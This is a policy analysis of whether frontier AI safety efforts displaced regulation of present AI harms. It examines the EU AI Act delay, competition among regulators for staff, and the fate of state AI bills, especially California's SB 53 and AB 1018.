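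Some of the timing fits the idea that the two sets of rules competed for resources. In November 2025 the code of practice for general-purpose models was finished, while the Commission still had about a dozen sets of guidelines to prepare, most of them about high-risk systems. These included guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements and on how companies should report serious incidents.

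But the Commission mostly worked in the order of the Act's deadlines. The bans, which deal with present harms, were due first, in February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them. The model rules were due next, in August 2025, and the high-risk rules a year later. The Commission would probably have followed the same order even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk.

The Omnibus is a better explanation than the code for why the guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, since the code had been finished long before. Once the Commission had proposed a delay, officials had little reason to hurry and some reason to wait, because lawmakers were changing the definitions that the guidelines had to explain.

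Most importantly, standards organisations write the standards, not the Commission. If the AI Office had never worked on the code, the standards would still have been late, and their lateness was the main official reason for the postponement. Work on the code may therefore have reduced the guidance available for the high-risk rules, but it probably did not cause the delay. An internal staffing plan that moved people from the high-risk guidelines to the code, against the wishes of the managers responsible for the guidelines, would be evidence of a larger effect.

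### Does the delay weaken people's rights?

Digital-rights groups opposed the wider package of changes when the Commission proposed it. The Commission's proposal says the changes should not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they leave the scope and main requirements of the high-risk rules as they were. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no real policy options to compare.

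That is not true of the final law, which narrows the definition of a safety component and moves most of the machinery requirements elsewhere. Those two changes don't affect hiring tools, but the delay does, and the Commission's answer doesn't address the people affected in the meantime. Someone rejected by hiring software in March 2027 would have had more protection under the old timetable. Existing discrimination and data protection law still applies, but the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, describes existing legislation as insufficient. It explains that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring tool has treated them unfairly. The Commission made that argument for having the rules, and it applies equally to the 16 months without them.

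The Commission could also have estimated the effects of alternatives, such as a shorter delay or letting the rules on hiring start before those on machinery. It might still have preferred its own plan, since rules may protect people badly if nobody knows how to follow them.

The amendment also includes some measures against present harms. It bans sexual deepfakes and lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. The final text extends it, under strict conditions, to companies that use those systems and to makers and users of other AI. It gives unfair scoring of applications for public permits as an example of such bias.

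### Could Brussels send its posts to national authorities?

The EU can't easily move posts from frontier supervision to the authorities that will police hiring and credit, a change that critics of its priorities might want. Separate budgets make a direct transfer almost impossible. The EU pays for the AI Office, while each government pays for its own regulators and must give them adequate resources. If the Commission abolished a post in the AI Office, the money would stay in the EU budget, perhaps for another Commission department or an AI research project, and none would go to national regulators.

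The EU could create a new grant for national supervisors without cutting the AI Office. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Dividing them among 27 countries would give each country one or two people and leave the EU with nobody to examine frontier models.

The Omnibus moves supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, although staff posts cannot move between them. The Commission expects this transfer to reduce governments' costs. Each government can decide whether to spend the savings on its remaining AI cases or on something else.

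The Commission can help national authorities in other ways. These authorities can propose joint investigations with the Commission and pay for advice from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can open a formal infringement procedure against a government that has failed to name its authorities. Preparing the case would take some of the Commission's lawyers' time, but it could push the government into funding an authority that the Commission has no power to fund.

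## Do testing institutes and regulators recruit the same specialists?

Lawmakers can approve money quickly, but an agency may need months to find the right person to hire. Even the faster routes into US federal jobs routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on bringing outside AI experts into government during a crisis. Testing institutes and regulators could therefore compete for the same few people even when their budgets are separate.

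### What each employer wants

The table compares technical jobs at the three bodies that examine frontier models with jobs at two regulators of present harms. The regulators are the ICO, which handles data protection in Britain, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which enforces a state privacy law that also covers workers and job applicants. Most of the details come from job notices: the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the ICO's *Principal Technology Advisor*, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* and a CalPrivacy advertisement. Transformer reported the AI Office's pay.

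| Employer and post | Annual pay | Work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, research engineer or scientist (2026) | £85,000–£95,000 expected | Tests whether models hide their abilities or reasoning | Almost any nationality |
| CAISI, AI research scientist (2025) | $120,579–$195,200 | Designs and runs evaluations of AI systems | US citizens |
| AI Office, various posts (2025) | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | Evaluates models and investigates breaches | EU citizens |
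| ICO, principal adviser on AI (2025) | £55,591–£62,974 | Advises on machine learning in policy and supervision | UK, Irish and Commonwealth nationals, and some other Europeans |
| CalPrivacy, research technologist (2026) | $114,084–$152,880 | Audits privacy, security and automated decisions | Anyone with the right to work in the US |

The ICO and AISI both want people who know machine learning well. AISI requires candidates to have run experiments on large language models and written research code, while the ICO requires them to show at interview that they can apply legislation to technology. A machine-learning researcher with an interest in law could do either job.

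CalPrivacy's technologists have less in common with AISI's. They may study advertising, cookies and tracking, and they explain their findings at hearings. A career specialist in web tracking would have little chance of being hired at AISI. But the overlap is growing. In *Audits Update*, CalPrivacy's chief auditor, Ross (2026), asked outside researchers how to audit a model's capacity to infer things about people and how to reduce its leaks of personal information. CalPrivacy also plans to start auditing automated decisions in 2027, when its new rules on them take effect. A model evaluator could help with all of this work.

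Security is another shared skill, since CalPrivacy audits companies' cybersecurity and a CAISI team looks for weaknesses in AI agents. NIST hires for that team under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", which lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants.

Much of the work against present harms needs quite different people. The ICO's *Job Description and Person Specification* for a litigation lawyer lists defending the regulator's decisions in tribunals and courts. The Massachusetts student loan case needed lawyers and an investigator, and the FTC's chairman wants more economists. AISI and CAISI could double their technical teams without hiring any lawyers, investigators or economists.

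The AI Office is different because it enforces a law. In its July 2026 call for staff, the European Commission asked legal officers for two or three years' experience in digital, competition or product safety law, including audits or investigations. Candidates could have gained that experience at another public authority, so the Office may well recruit lawyers from the national regulators that are supposed to police hiring tools. It also needs technical staff to work on present harms. Its Regulation and Compliance unit advertised for a team leader on technical requirements and product assessment (European Commission, *Team Leader Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products*, 2025).

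### Can a regulator match the pay?

AISI pays considerably more than the ICO for similar knowledge. By January 2026 the ICO had raised the starting range for principal technology advisers to between £57,815 and £65,021. An adviser at the top of that range would gain about £20,000 by accepting AISI's lowest expected offer. The ICO's larger pension contribution reduces the difference to about £14,000. The ICO's Director of Technology Regulation, who leads its technology directorate, earns £91,276 to £104,513, not much more than AISI's lowest expected offer.

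The difference comes from a "technical allowance" of at least £40,805, which AISI adds to the researcher's basic salary of £44,195. The basic salary alone is less than the ICO adviser's. AISI can pay the allowance because the job sits outside the normal civil service pay framework for digital staff. Giving two ICO advisers an extra £20,000 each would cost £40,000 a year, or about 0.03% of the ICO's income of about £121 million. The ICO would probably have to pay its other technologists more as well, but ministers could narrow the gap without taking anything from AISI.

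In the United States, starting pay is much closer. CalPrivacy normally starts newcomers to state government at the bottom of its range, about $6,500 below CAISI's minimum. CAISI's maximum is about $42,000 higher than CalPrivacy's, so it can pay experienced people more. But of the two, only CalPrivacy can hire specialists who aren't US citizens.

### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

Low pay and slow procedures were already slowing the AI Office's recruitment in 2025. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but were not competitive for AI experts. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates took other jobs while waiting for a decision.

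The Office's choice is further limited because it can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few Europeans have the necessary expertise, and that many of these experts had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The 2026 call also requires candidates to know two EU languages and pass a computer-based test.

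The Office's work on present harms causes none of these obstacles. Its pay scales and citizenship rule would be the same if it worked only on frontier safety. Its closest public-sector rival for staff is AISI, which can pay more and hire people of almost any nationality. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

### The US hiring drive of 2023–24

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started a "National AI Talent Surge" across the federal government. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that by the end of March 2024 agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI and related jobs, and special technology programmes had hired another 22. Civilian agencies planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and expected to need at least 350 more after that. The task force acknowledged that government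 could not match private pay for technical jobs, but applications in early 2024 were double those in similar periods of the previous two years.

The hiring drive covered both frontier risks and present harms. Recruits were to make sure that powerful models were safe, and the jobs included civil-rights professionals who would look for algorithmic bias. In principle, a statistician who applied through the government's single website could have been hired for either kind of work.

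But most of the recruits worked on something else. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* describes them using AI to shorten waits for Social Security, simplify tax returns and help veterans track their medical care. The Department of Homeland Security was hiring 50 technologists for work that included air travel and border security. The Defense Department, which is not included in the civilian totals, planned to hire more than 9,000 people for AI and related jobs by fiscal year 2025. If bias investigators lost potential colleagues to another part of government, they probably lost them to agencies that wanted to use AI.

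By October 2024 the White House had counted 250 hires, according to Lawfare. The following spring Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about that many, estimated that only 10% still had federal jobs. That is one person's estimate, and Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration, but other former officials also told Bennett that most of the recruits had left.

Many were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation when the mass layoffs began in February 2025 (Brookings). The layoffs also threatened frontier testing, because a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST put the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) at risk (Lawfare). Across the whole government, 386,826 people left between January 2025 and January 2026, and only about 122,000 joined (Fortune, 2026). The dismissals and the threat to frontier testing had a common cause, since the administration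 was shrinking the whole civil service.

The layoffs may also make later recruitment harder for both agendas. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's AI coordination office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now think twice about working in government.

### Who pays for Congress's AI advisers?

Private donors pay for some of the people who advise lawmakers on AI. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps place them. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

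Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the Open Philanthropy-funded network's focus on existential risk would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress would give AI only one burst of attention, so it mattered which risks lawmakers considered. A spokesman for the think tank RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funds, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time.

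Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or assign fellows to particular offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he added that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes, and that fellows had worked on subjects including auditing AI tools for equity. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but would not require any particular worldview. So the programme probably attracted people worried about catastrophe.

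*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) called this influence covert. That seems too strong, because Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

The fellowships don't obviously take staff from work on present harms. Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year, so a Senate office could take one without giving up an employee. Present-harm work could lose out later if a committee hires its fellow permanently, because the post then comes out of the committee's own staff budget. The Senate Commerce Committee did hire its Horizon fellow permanently, but that fellow had worked largely on a law to support the semiconductor industry, which belongs to neither agenda. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* states that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service, though Founders Pledge recommends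 Horizon to donors and so has a reason to present the programme favourably.

TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also place technical fellows in Congress, through programmes that cover technology or science in general. Stanford HAI, a university institute, had nine people in the first group of a fellowship linking AI ethics with public service. In 2026 CalPrivacy advertised a legal fellowship at about $63,000 to $79,000 a year (CalPrivacy's *Honors Privacy Fellow*), but it pays the fellow from its own budget. Horizon's donors have therefore given the frontier-risk agenda an advantage in Congress that a state privacy regulator would have to pay for itself. They would have set back the present-harm agenda if they would otherwise have funded civil-rights fellows, which seems unlikely for a foundation focused on catastrophe.

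### The larger rival

AI companies compete for these specialists far more strongly than testing institutes or regulators do. Their technical staff can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer, while AISI's highest advertised salary is £145,000. An ICO adviser looking for higher pay would therefore earn much more at a company than at AISI. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the leading companies employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while the US government's teams are small and overstretched. It warns that agencies could end up competing for the same people in a crisis, but it is referring to emergencies such as cyberattacks and biological threats, when mostly security agencies would be competing.

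People move from companies into government. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google. Sabrina Ross, CalPrivacy's chief auditor, had most recently been a public policy director at Meta (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Privacy Agency Taps Meta Alum To Head New Audits Unit*). Some also move between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the AI Office, and at least two people went the other way. None of these people left a regulator of present harms for a testing institute. But this is a small and mostly senior group, and a junior adviser could have moved from the ICO to AISI without anyone reporting it.

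If AISI had never opened, Irving would more likely have stayed at DeepMind than joined the ICO for half the money or less. AISI more plausibly takes a recruit from the ICO when a recent machine-learning graduate wants to work in government and chooses AISI because it pays £20,000 more. Losing even one such graduate could matter to a regulator with few specialists. In September 2025 the ICO was trying to fill two AI adviser posts, one lasting only until March 2027. Its records of why candidates turned down offers and where departing staff went would show how often it loses people to AISI.

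## How is time shared among AI bills in US state legislatures?

A regulator that is short of specialists can offer higher pay, but a state legislature cannot easily add weeks to its session. Frontier-model bills and automated-decision bills could therefore compete for time wherever one legislature considers both. But both face much more competition from bills on other AI topics. In 2025 and 2026, states passed far more laws on deepfakes, chatbots and health care than on frontier models.

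### From the sponsor to the governor

Most states have two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only in odd-numbered years, so 46 legislatures met in 2026 (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026)). Some sessions are very short. New Mexico's lasts at most 30 days in even-numbered years, according to Niparko's *AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Its lawmakers may then consider only budget and revenue bills, bills the governor asks for, and bills the governor vetoed after the previous session.

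A bill can run out of time at several stages. It first needs a sponsor, and some states cap how many bills each legislator can introduce. Colorado normally allows five a year. A committee must then hear the bill before a deadline, and many states set a "crossover" date by which it must pass its first chamber. If the bill would cost the state money, a fiscal committee usually must also approve it. California's appropriations committees hold back most bills above a cost threshold, then decide on hundreds of them in a single day. The full chamber must find time for a vote, often in the crowded last days of the session. The governor then has a limited period to sign or veto the bill.

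Missing a deadline doesn't always kill a bill. Of the 44 states that were halfway through a two-year session at the start of 2026, 23 let legislators carry on with bills from 2025, according to MultiState. In the other 21, sponsors had to introduce them again.

### Which limits hold AI bills back?

State legislators have been able to introduce many AI bills. MultiState counted 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Caps on introductions mainly constrain individual sponsors, who also have limited time to negotiate for each bill.

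Two California legislators, Steve Padilla and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, each sponsored a chatbot bill and an automated-decision bill in 2025. Both chatbot bills passed both chambers, but neither automated-decision bill had passed more than one by October, according to *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). The sponsors may have put more effort into the chatbot bills, or those bills may have had more support. A third legislator, Scott Wiener, sponsored the state's frontier-model bill.

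Session length is a stricter limit in a state like New Mexico, where most AI bills need the governor's invitation in even-numbered years. A governor who invited a bill on frontier models but not one on hiring software would be directly choosing frontier risks over present harms.

Fiscal committees are probably a bigger obstacle for automated-decision bills than for frontier-model bills. A frontier-model law covers a handful of companies, so it is fairly cheap to enforce. An automated-decision law can cover thousands of employers, and sometimes the state's own agencies. Such a bill could therefore fail because of its cost even in a year with no frontier-model bills.

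The signing period rarely limits how many AI bills become law, because a governor can sign any number of them. Gluck and colleagues counted 20 bills affecting industry that had passed both chambers in 2025, nine of which still needed a signature. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, later vetoed three of the nine. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two of them, Bauer-Kahan's chatbot bill and a bill on digital replicas of real people. The third, SB 7, dealt with automated decisions about workers. These vetoes don't show a shortage of time, but one AI bill could still displace another politically if a governor signed the first to make it easier to veto the second.

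Whether a bill passes seems to depend more on support than on time. In 2025 states enacted 68 of 301 deepfake bills (23%) but only nine of 83 bills on AI in health care (11%), though both kinds of bill faced the same calendars (MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*). Most of the deepfake laws dealt with sexual images, and few legislators want to vote against such a bill. A narrow, popular bill also needs less debate, so it is easier to fit in near the end of a session.

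### How many AI laws have states passed?

States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, according to Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, published annually by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. They had enacted another 109 by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 a year earlier, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. If states add 38 more in the second half of 2026, as they did in the second half of 2025, the year's total will be about 147.

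The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026, according to Niparko, writing in late November. Five months of new laws could hardly explain the gap between 109 and 280, so the NCSL probably defines an AI law more broadly.

| Who counts | What they count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU centre | AI laws enacted | 159 | 109 by 1 July |
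| NCSL | AI-related legislation of all kinds | 1,033 bills tracked by summer | 1,539 introduced, 280 enacted by late November |
| MultiState | Bills on AI and related technology, such as self-driving cars | 1,208 introduced, 145 enacted | no full-year count |
| FPF | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 introduced, 20 passed | no full-year count |

Twenty-nine states had passed AI laws in 2026 by July, down from 39 a year earlier. Brennen suggests that federal efforts to override state AI laws may have discouraged some states. Four legislatures also did not meet in 2026, which could account for up to four of the ten states in that drop. Three of those four, Texas, Montana and Nevada, had passed four of the 20 bills on FPF's list for 2025.

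### What the bills were about

FPF and the NYU centre sort bills differently. At FPF, Gluck and colleagues used 18 categories and left out bills that mainly dealt with criminal law, elections, housing or education, so they missed most deepfake laws and perhaps some bills on screening tenants. The NYU centre counts laws on AI in any field but treats data centres and children's online safety as separate subjects, so a law about children and chatbots could fit under two headings.

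In the table, the 2025 figures come from FPF. Each share is out of all the category labels FPF gave its 210 bills, and some bills seem to have more than one label. The enacted column covers the 17 bills left after Newsom's three vetoes and counts each bill once. The automated-decision row combines FPF's categories for high-risk decisions, employment and finance. Most of the 2026 figures come from Brennen and from *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

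| Kind of bill | Share introduced, 2025 | Enacted, 2025 | Introduced, 2026 | Enacted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model | 2.9% | 2 | in at least 6 states | 1 |
| Automated-decision | 21.7% | 2 | in at least 12 states | no new broad law by July |
| Chatbot and child-safety | 3.8% | 4 | about 126 | 14 by July, more since |
| Health | 8.8% | 4 | no count | at least 6 by July |
| Pricing | no separate category | 0 | in at least 12 states | several by July |
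| Other | about 63% | 5 | no count | no count |

New York's 2025 budget did regulate pricing, requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. The table counts the budget under companion chatbots, which it also regulated.

Frontier-model bills were few, even under a broad definition. FPF put another 5.4% of its labels under "AI safety", a category for rules such as compulsory safety testing. Even if all of those bills were about frontier models, the total would be 8.3%, well under half the automated-decision share. By October 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had full frontier-model laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Connecticut had passed only one of the usual provisions, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

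Counts of AI bills by topic can depend heavily on the categories used. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (Public Utility Center, University of Florida, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes combined, while MultiState counted 301 on deepfakes alone. The NCSL's 2025 categories include health, housing and elections but not frontier models or chatbots, so its totals cannot show how bills on either of those topics fared.

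### Chatbots become the busiest field

Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, were the most active area of state AI legislation in 2026. Legislators took up the subject after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and sexual conversations with children. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Early in 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states. By November there were nearly 126 in 37 states (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

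Many of these bills passed quickly. In mid-April, Nebraska became the fourth state to enact a chatbot law that year (Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026)). By 1 July the NYU centre had counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots. California has since enacted more bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to a technology trade group's summary (Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026)).

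Most of the laws require companies to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in eight of the states that passed them, and Democrats did in six. The parties still disagree about details, with Republicans more likely to want strict age checks and parental supervision.

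Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write that chatbots and child safety "absorb the oxygen in state capitols". If so, frontier-model bills may also have lost time to these topics. But chatbot rules mostly deal with harms children already face, so a hiring bill that lost its hearing to a chatbot bill would have lost it to another bill about present harms.

A bill's supporters can sometimes take it directly to voters if the legislature is crowded or hostile. After Newsom vetoed Bauer-Kahan's bill, its backers turned it into a proposed ballot initiative (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026)).

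### Broad discrimination bills fail while narrower rules spread

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Legislators in other states introduced dozens of comprehensive bills on the same problem in 2025, and Brennen and colleagues report that all of them failed. In 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed its own law before it took full effect. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

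Of the roughly 25 bills on high-risk automated decisions in FPF's 2025 data, 19 never got past introduction, so they were not waiting for a vote in the last week of a session. They may have lacked a hearing, but Gluck and colleagues give a more direct reason, which is that industry and free-market groups argued that broad laws would hold back innovation and copy the EU. Brennen and colleagues partly attribute the failures to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes. They also think the administration's push to block state AI laws seems to have encouraged some Democratic states to act, with New York's frontier-model law as an example. Federal politics may therefore have hurt bills on automated decisions and helped bills on frontier models, without either group taking legislative time from the other.

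Narrower rules did better. By July 2026, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington had passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. Connecticut and Nebraska had limited or regulated AI-adjusted pricing. Broad laws against bias have nearly vanished, but Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) reports that some of the year's new laws impose duties not to discriminate.

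These laws are only a partial substitute. An insurance law can help a patient whose insurer uses software to deny payment for treatment, but not a job applicant rejected by hiring software. Many of the 2025 laws only require companies to disclose that they use AI.

### What can the counts show about displacement?

Most legislatures had few or no frontier-model bills, so it is unlikely that these bills displaced other AI bills by filling legislative calendars. Gluck and colleagues name only five states with such bills in 2025: California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois. Virginia and Connecticut are not on that list, yet broad automated-decision bills failed in both states that year. Virginia's governor vetoed its bill, and Connecticut's passed only the state senate, after legislators had removed most of its substance.

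Deepfakes are a larger competitor for legislative time. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 AI laws, including 67 on deepfakes and two on frontier models. But counting bills is a poor way to measure time. A legislature can pass a deepfake bill after one short hearing, while California spent two years on frontier models, including a veto in 2024 and an expert report on what to do next. Copying another state's bill is much quicker, and one Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text. Two frontier-model laws could therefore have taken more of legislators' time than 20 deepfake laws. A national count would not show this, or whether a committee that heard a frontier-model bill would otherwise have heard one on hiring software.

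Some bills address both present harms and frontier risks. In 2026 legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah added child-protection duties to frontier-model bills, and a Vermont bill covers risks that other states divide between frontier-model and automated-decision bills. A hearing on such a bill covers both subjects, but opponents can then block both with a single vote.

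## What happened in states that considered both kinds of bill?

Bill histories can sometimes show whether one bill displaced another. California is the best state to examine because its legislature considered a frontier-model bill and a broad automated-decision bill at the same time in both 2024 and 2025. Colorado is a useful comparison because its anti-discrimination law collapsed even though the state had no frontier-model law.

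### California loses both bills in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols, build in a way to shut the models down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Wiener's next bill.

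Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have required companies to assess automated decision tools before first using them and every year afterwards, but it never reached the governor. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, objected that the bill would have affected every industry, and counts it among those it helped stop.

Bauer-Kahan had to put off her proposal in three sessions in a row, from 2023 to 2025, the news site CalMatters (2025) reports. The first delay came before Wiener introduced SB 1047. SB 1047 got further than AB 2930, which could mean that legislators had put their effort into the frontier bill, but that would not explain the 2023 delay.

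### Two bills, the same committees

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The bill requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns.

Bauer-Kahan's new bill, AB 1018, would have required developers to test decision systems for bias. It would also have given people facing a decision about a job, a home, a loan or medical care the right to know that software was involved, correct mistakes and appeal. The table compares it with SB 53, using the analysis of SB 53 and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

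| | SB 53 (frontier models) | AB 1018 (automated decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups behind it | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | TechEquity Action, Service Employees International Union (SEIU) California |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0, 8 April | 11–2, 15 July |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | 6–0, 23 May | 5–2, 29 August |
| Full vote in its first chamber | 37–0, 28 May | 50–16, 2 June |
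| Estimated public cost | low millions of dollars a year | possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| Listed opponents | 8 | about 85 |
| Result in 2025 | became law | held until 2026 |

Both bills went through the Senate's judiciary and appropriations committees, but months apart, because each chamber deals with its own members' bills first. Wiener also voted for AB 1018 in the judiciary committee, which suggests he didn't see it as a rival.

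The Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 53 back with other costly bills for a month, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). AI bills compete with many unrelated ones at that stage. A California State Assembly list of bills at the same stage includes SB 7, on automated decisions about workers, alongside bills on election signatures, illegal drugs and single-use plastic.

SB 53 and AB 1018 came closest to competing for time in the last week of the session. The Assembly had substantially changed SB 53, so the bill had to return to the privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired. At the hearing on 11 September, she allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). That same week, Samantha Gordon of TechEquity saw more lobbyists trying to kill AB 1018 in the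 Senate than she had seen working against any previous AI bill. SB 53 took some of Bauer-Kahan's time when she most needed it for her own bill, AB 1018, but eight minutes of main testimony can hardly have decided that bill's outcome.

On 12 September, the Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, and Bauer-Kahan announced that AB 1018 would wait until 2026. The legislature did pass SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which would have made employers give 30 days' notice before using automated systems to manage workers. McNerney had just removed workers' right to appeal and a ban on predicting their political beliefs or emotions from the bill. So legislators still had time to pass an automated-decision bill, at least a narrower one.

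### Why AB 1018 had ten times as many opponents

SB 53 places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AB 1018 would have covered anyone who used software to make important decisions about people, including landlords, hospitals, banks and courts. Seven of SB 53's eight listed opponents, all technology or business groups, also opposed AB 1018. The other opponents of AB 1018 included dentists, credit unions, staffing agencies and about a dozen local chambers of commerce. Few of these other opponents had any reason to care about SB 53.

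The University of California supported SB 53 but opposed AB 1018. SB 53 included plans for a public computing cluster that the university might run, while AB 1018 would have cost its hospitals an estimated $42 million at first and $24 million a year after that. The university could have taken both positions without preferring frontier safety to fairness.

The two cost estimates differ mostly because AB 1018 would have applied to government's own use of software. Enforcing SB 53 would cost the state's Justice Department about $2 million a year for eight staff. Enforcing AB 1018 would cost that department and the Civil Rights Department less than $5 million combined. But counties, courts and state agencies would also have had to comply with AB 1018, and the courts alone expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

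Those larger estimates were doubtful. The State Water Board complained that the bill's definition was vague enough to cover Excel workbooks. The state's technology department had concluded in May that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, although CalMatters found evidence that some had in the past. If the department was right, the bill would have cost state agencies little.

Wiener and Bauer-Kahan both made concessions. Wiener dropped compulsory audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The frontier developer Anthropic then endorsed the bill (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*), though OpenAI still opposed it. Bauer-Kahan exempted generative AI and delayed the audit requirement to 2030, but she was bargaining with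 far more industries, and a concession that satisfied a software company might be of no use to a hospital. CalChamber (2025) continued to warn of liability for small businesses and higher prices for consumers.

The groups backing the bills mostly didn't treat them as rivals. TechEquity Action and SEIU California, the groups behind the present-harms bill, AB 1018, both supported the frontier bill, SB 53, as did the state's union federation. Less support went the other way. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 53, supported AB 1018, but Encode and Secure AI Project, the two SB 53 sponsors most focused on AI safety, are not on the list of AB 1018's supporters.

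### Did Newsom trade one for the other?

Newsom's time may have been scarcer than the legislature's. Encode said that the governor's office helped shape SB 53's final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. AB 1018's supporters postponed their bill partly to negotiate with him. If his advisers could handle only one difficult AI bill that month, SB 53 may have helped delay AB 1018 until the next year.

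Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had worried about AI fellows in Congress, told CalMatters it was disappointing that AB 1018 "isn't the priority for AI policy folks at this time". That comes close to alleging displacement, but Raji mainly blamed the delay on corporate influence. Bauer-Kahan also had more than 70 opponents to talk to, which would have taken months even without SB 53. A message from the governor's office asking Bauer-Kahan to wait until it finished with SB 53 would be much stronger evidence of displacement.

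That autumn Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7. SB 53 was a celebrated AI law, but signing it did not appease the unions over the veto. In early 2026 labour leaders told Newsom that their support for a presidential bid would depend on what he did about AI. They backed nine bills, and he signed seven (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

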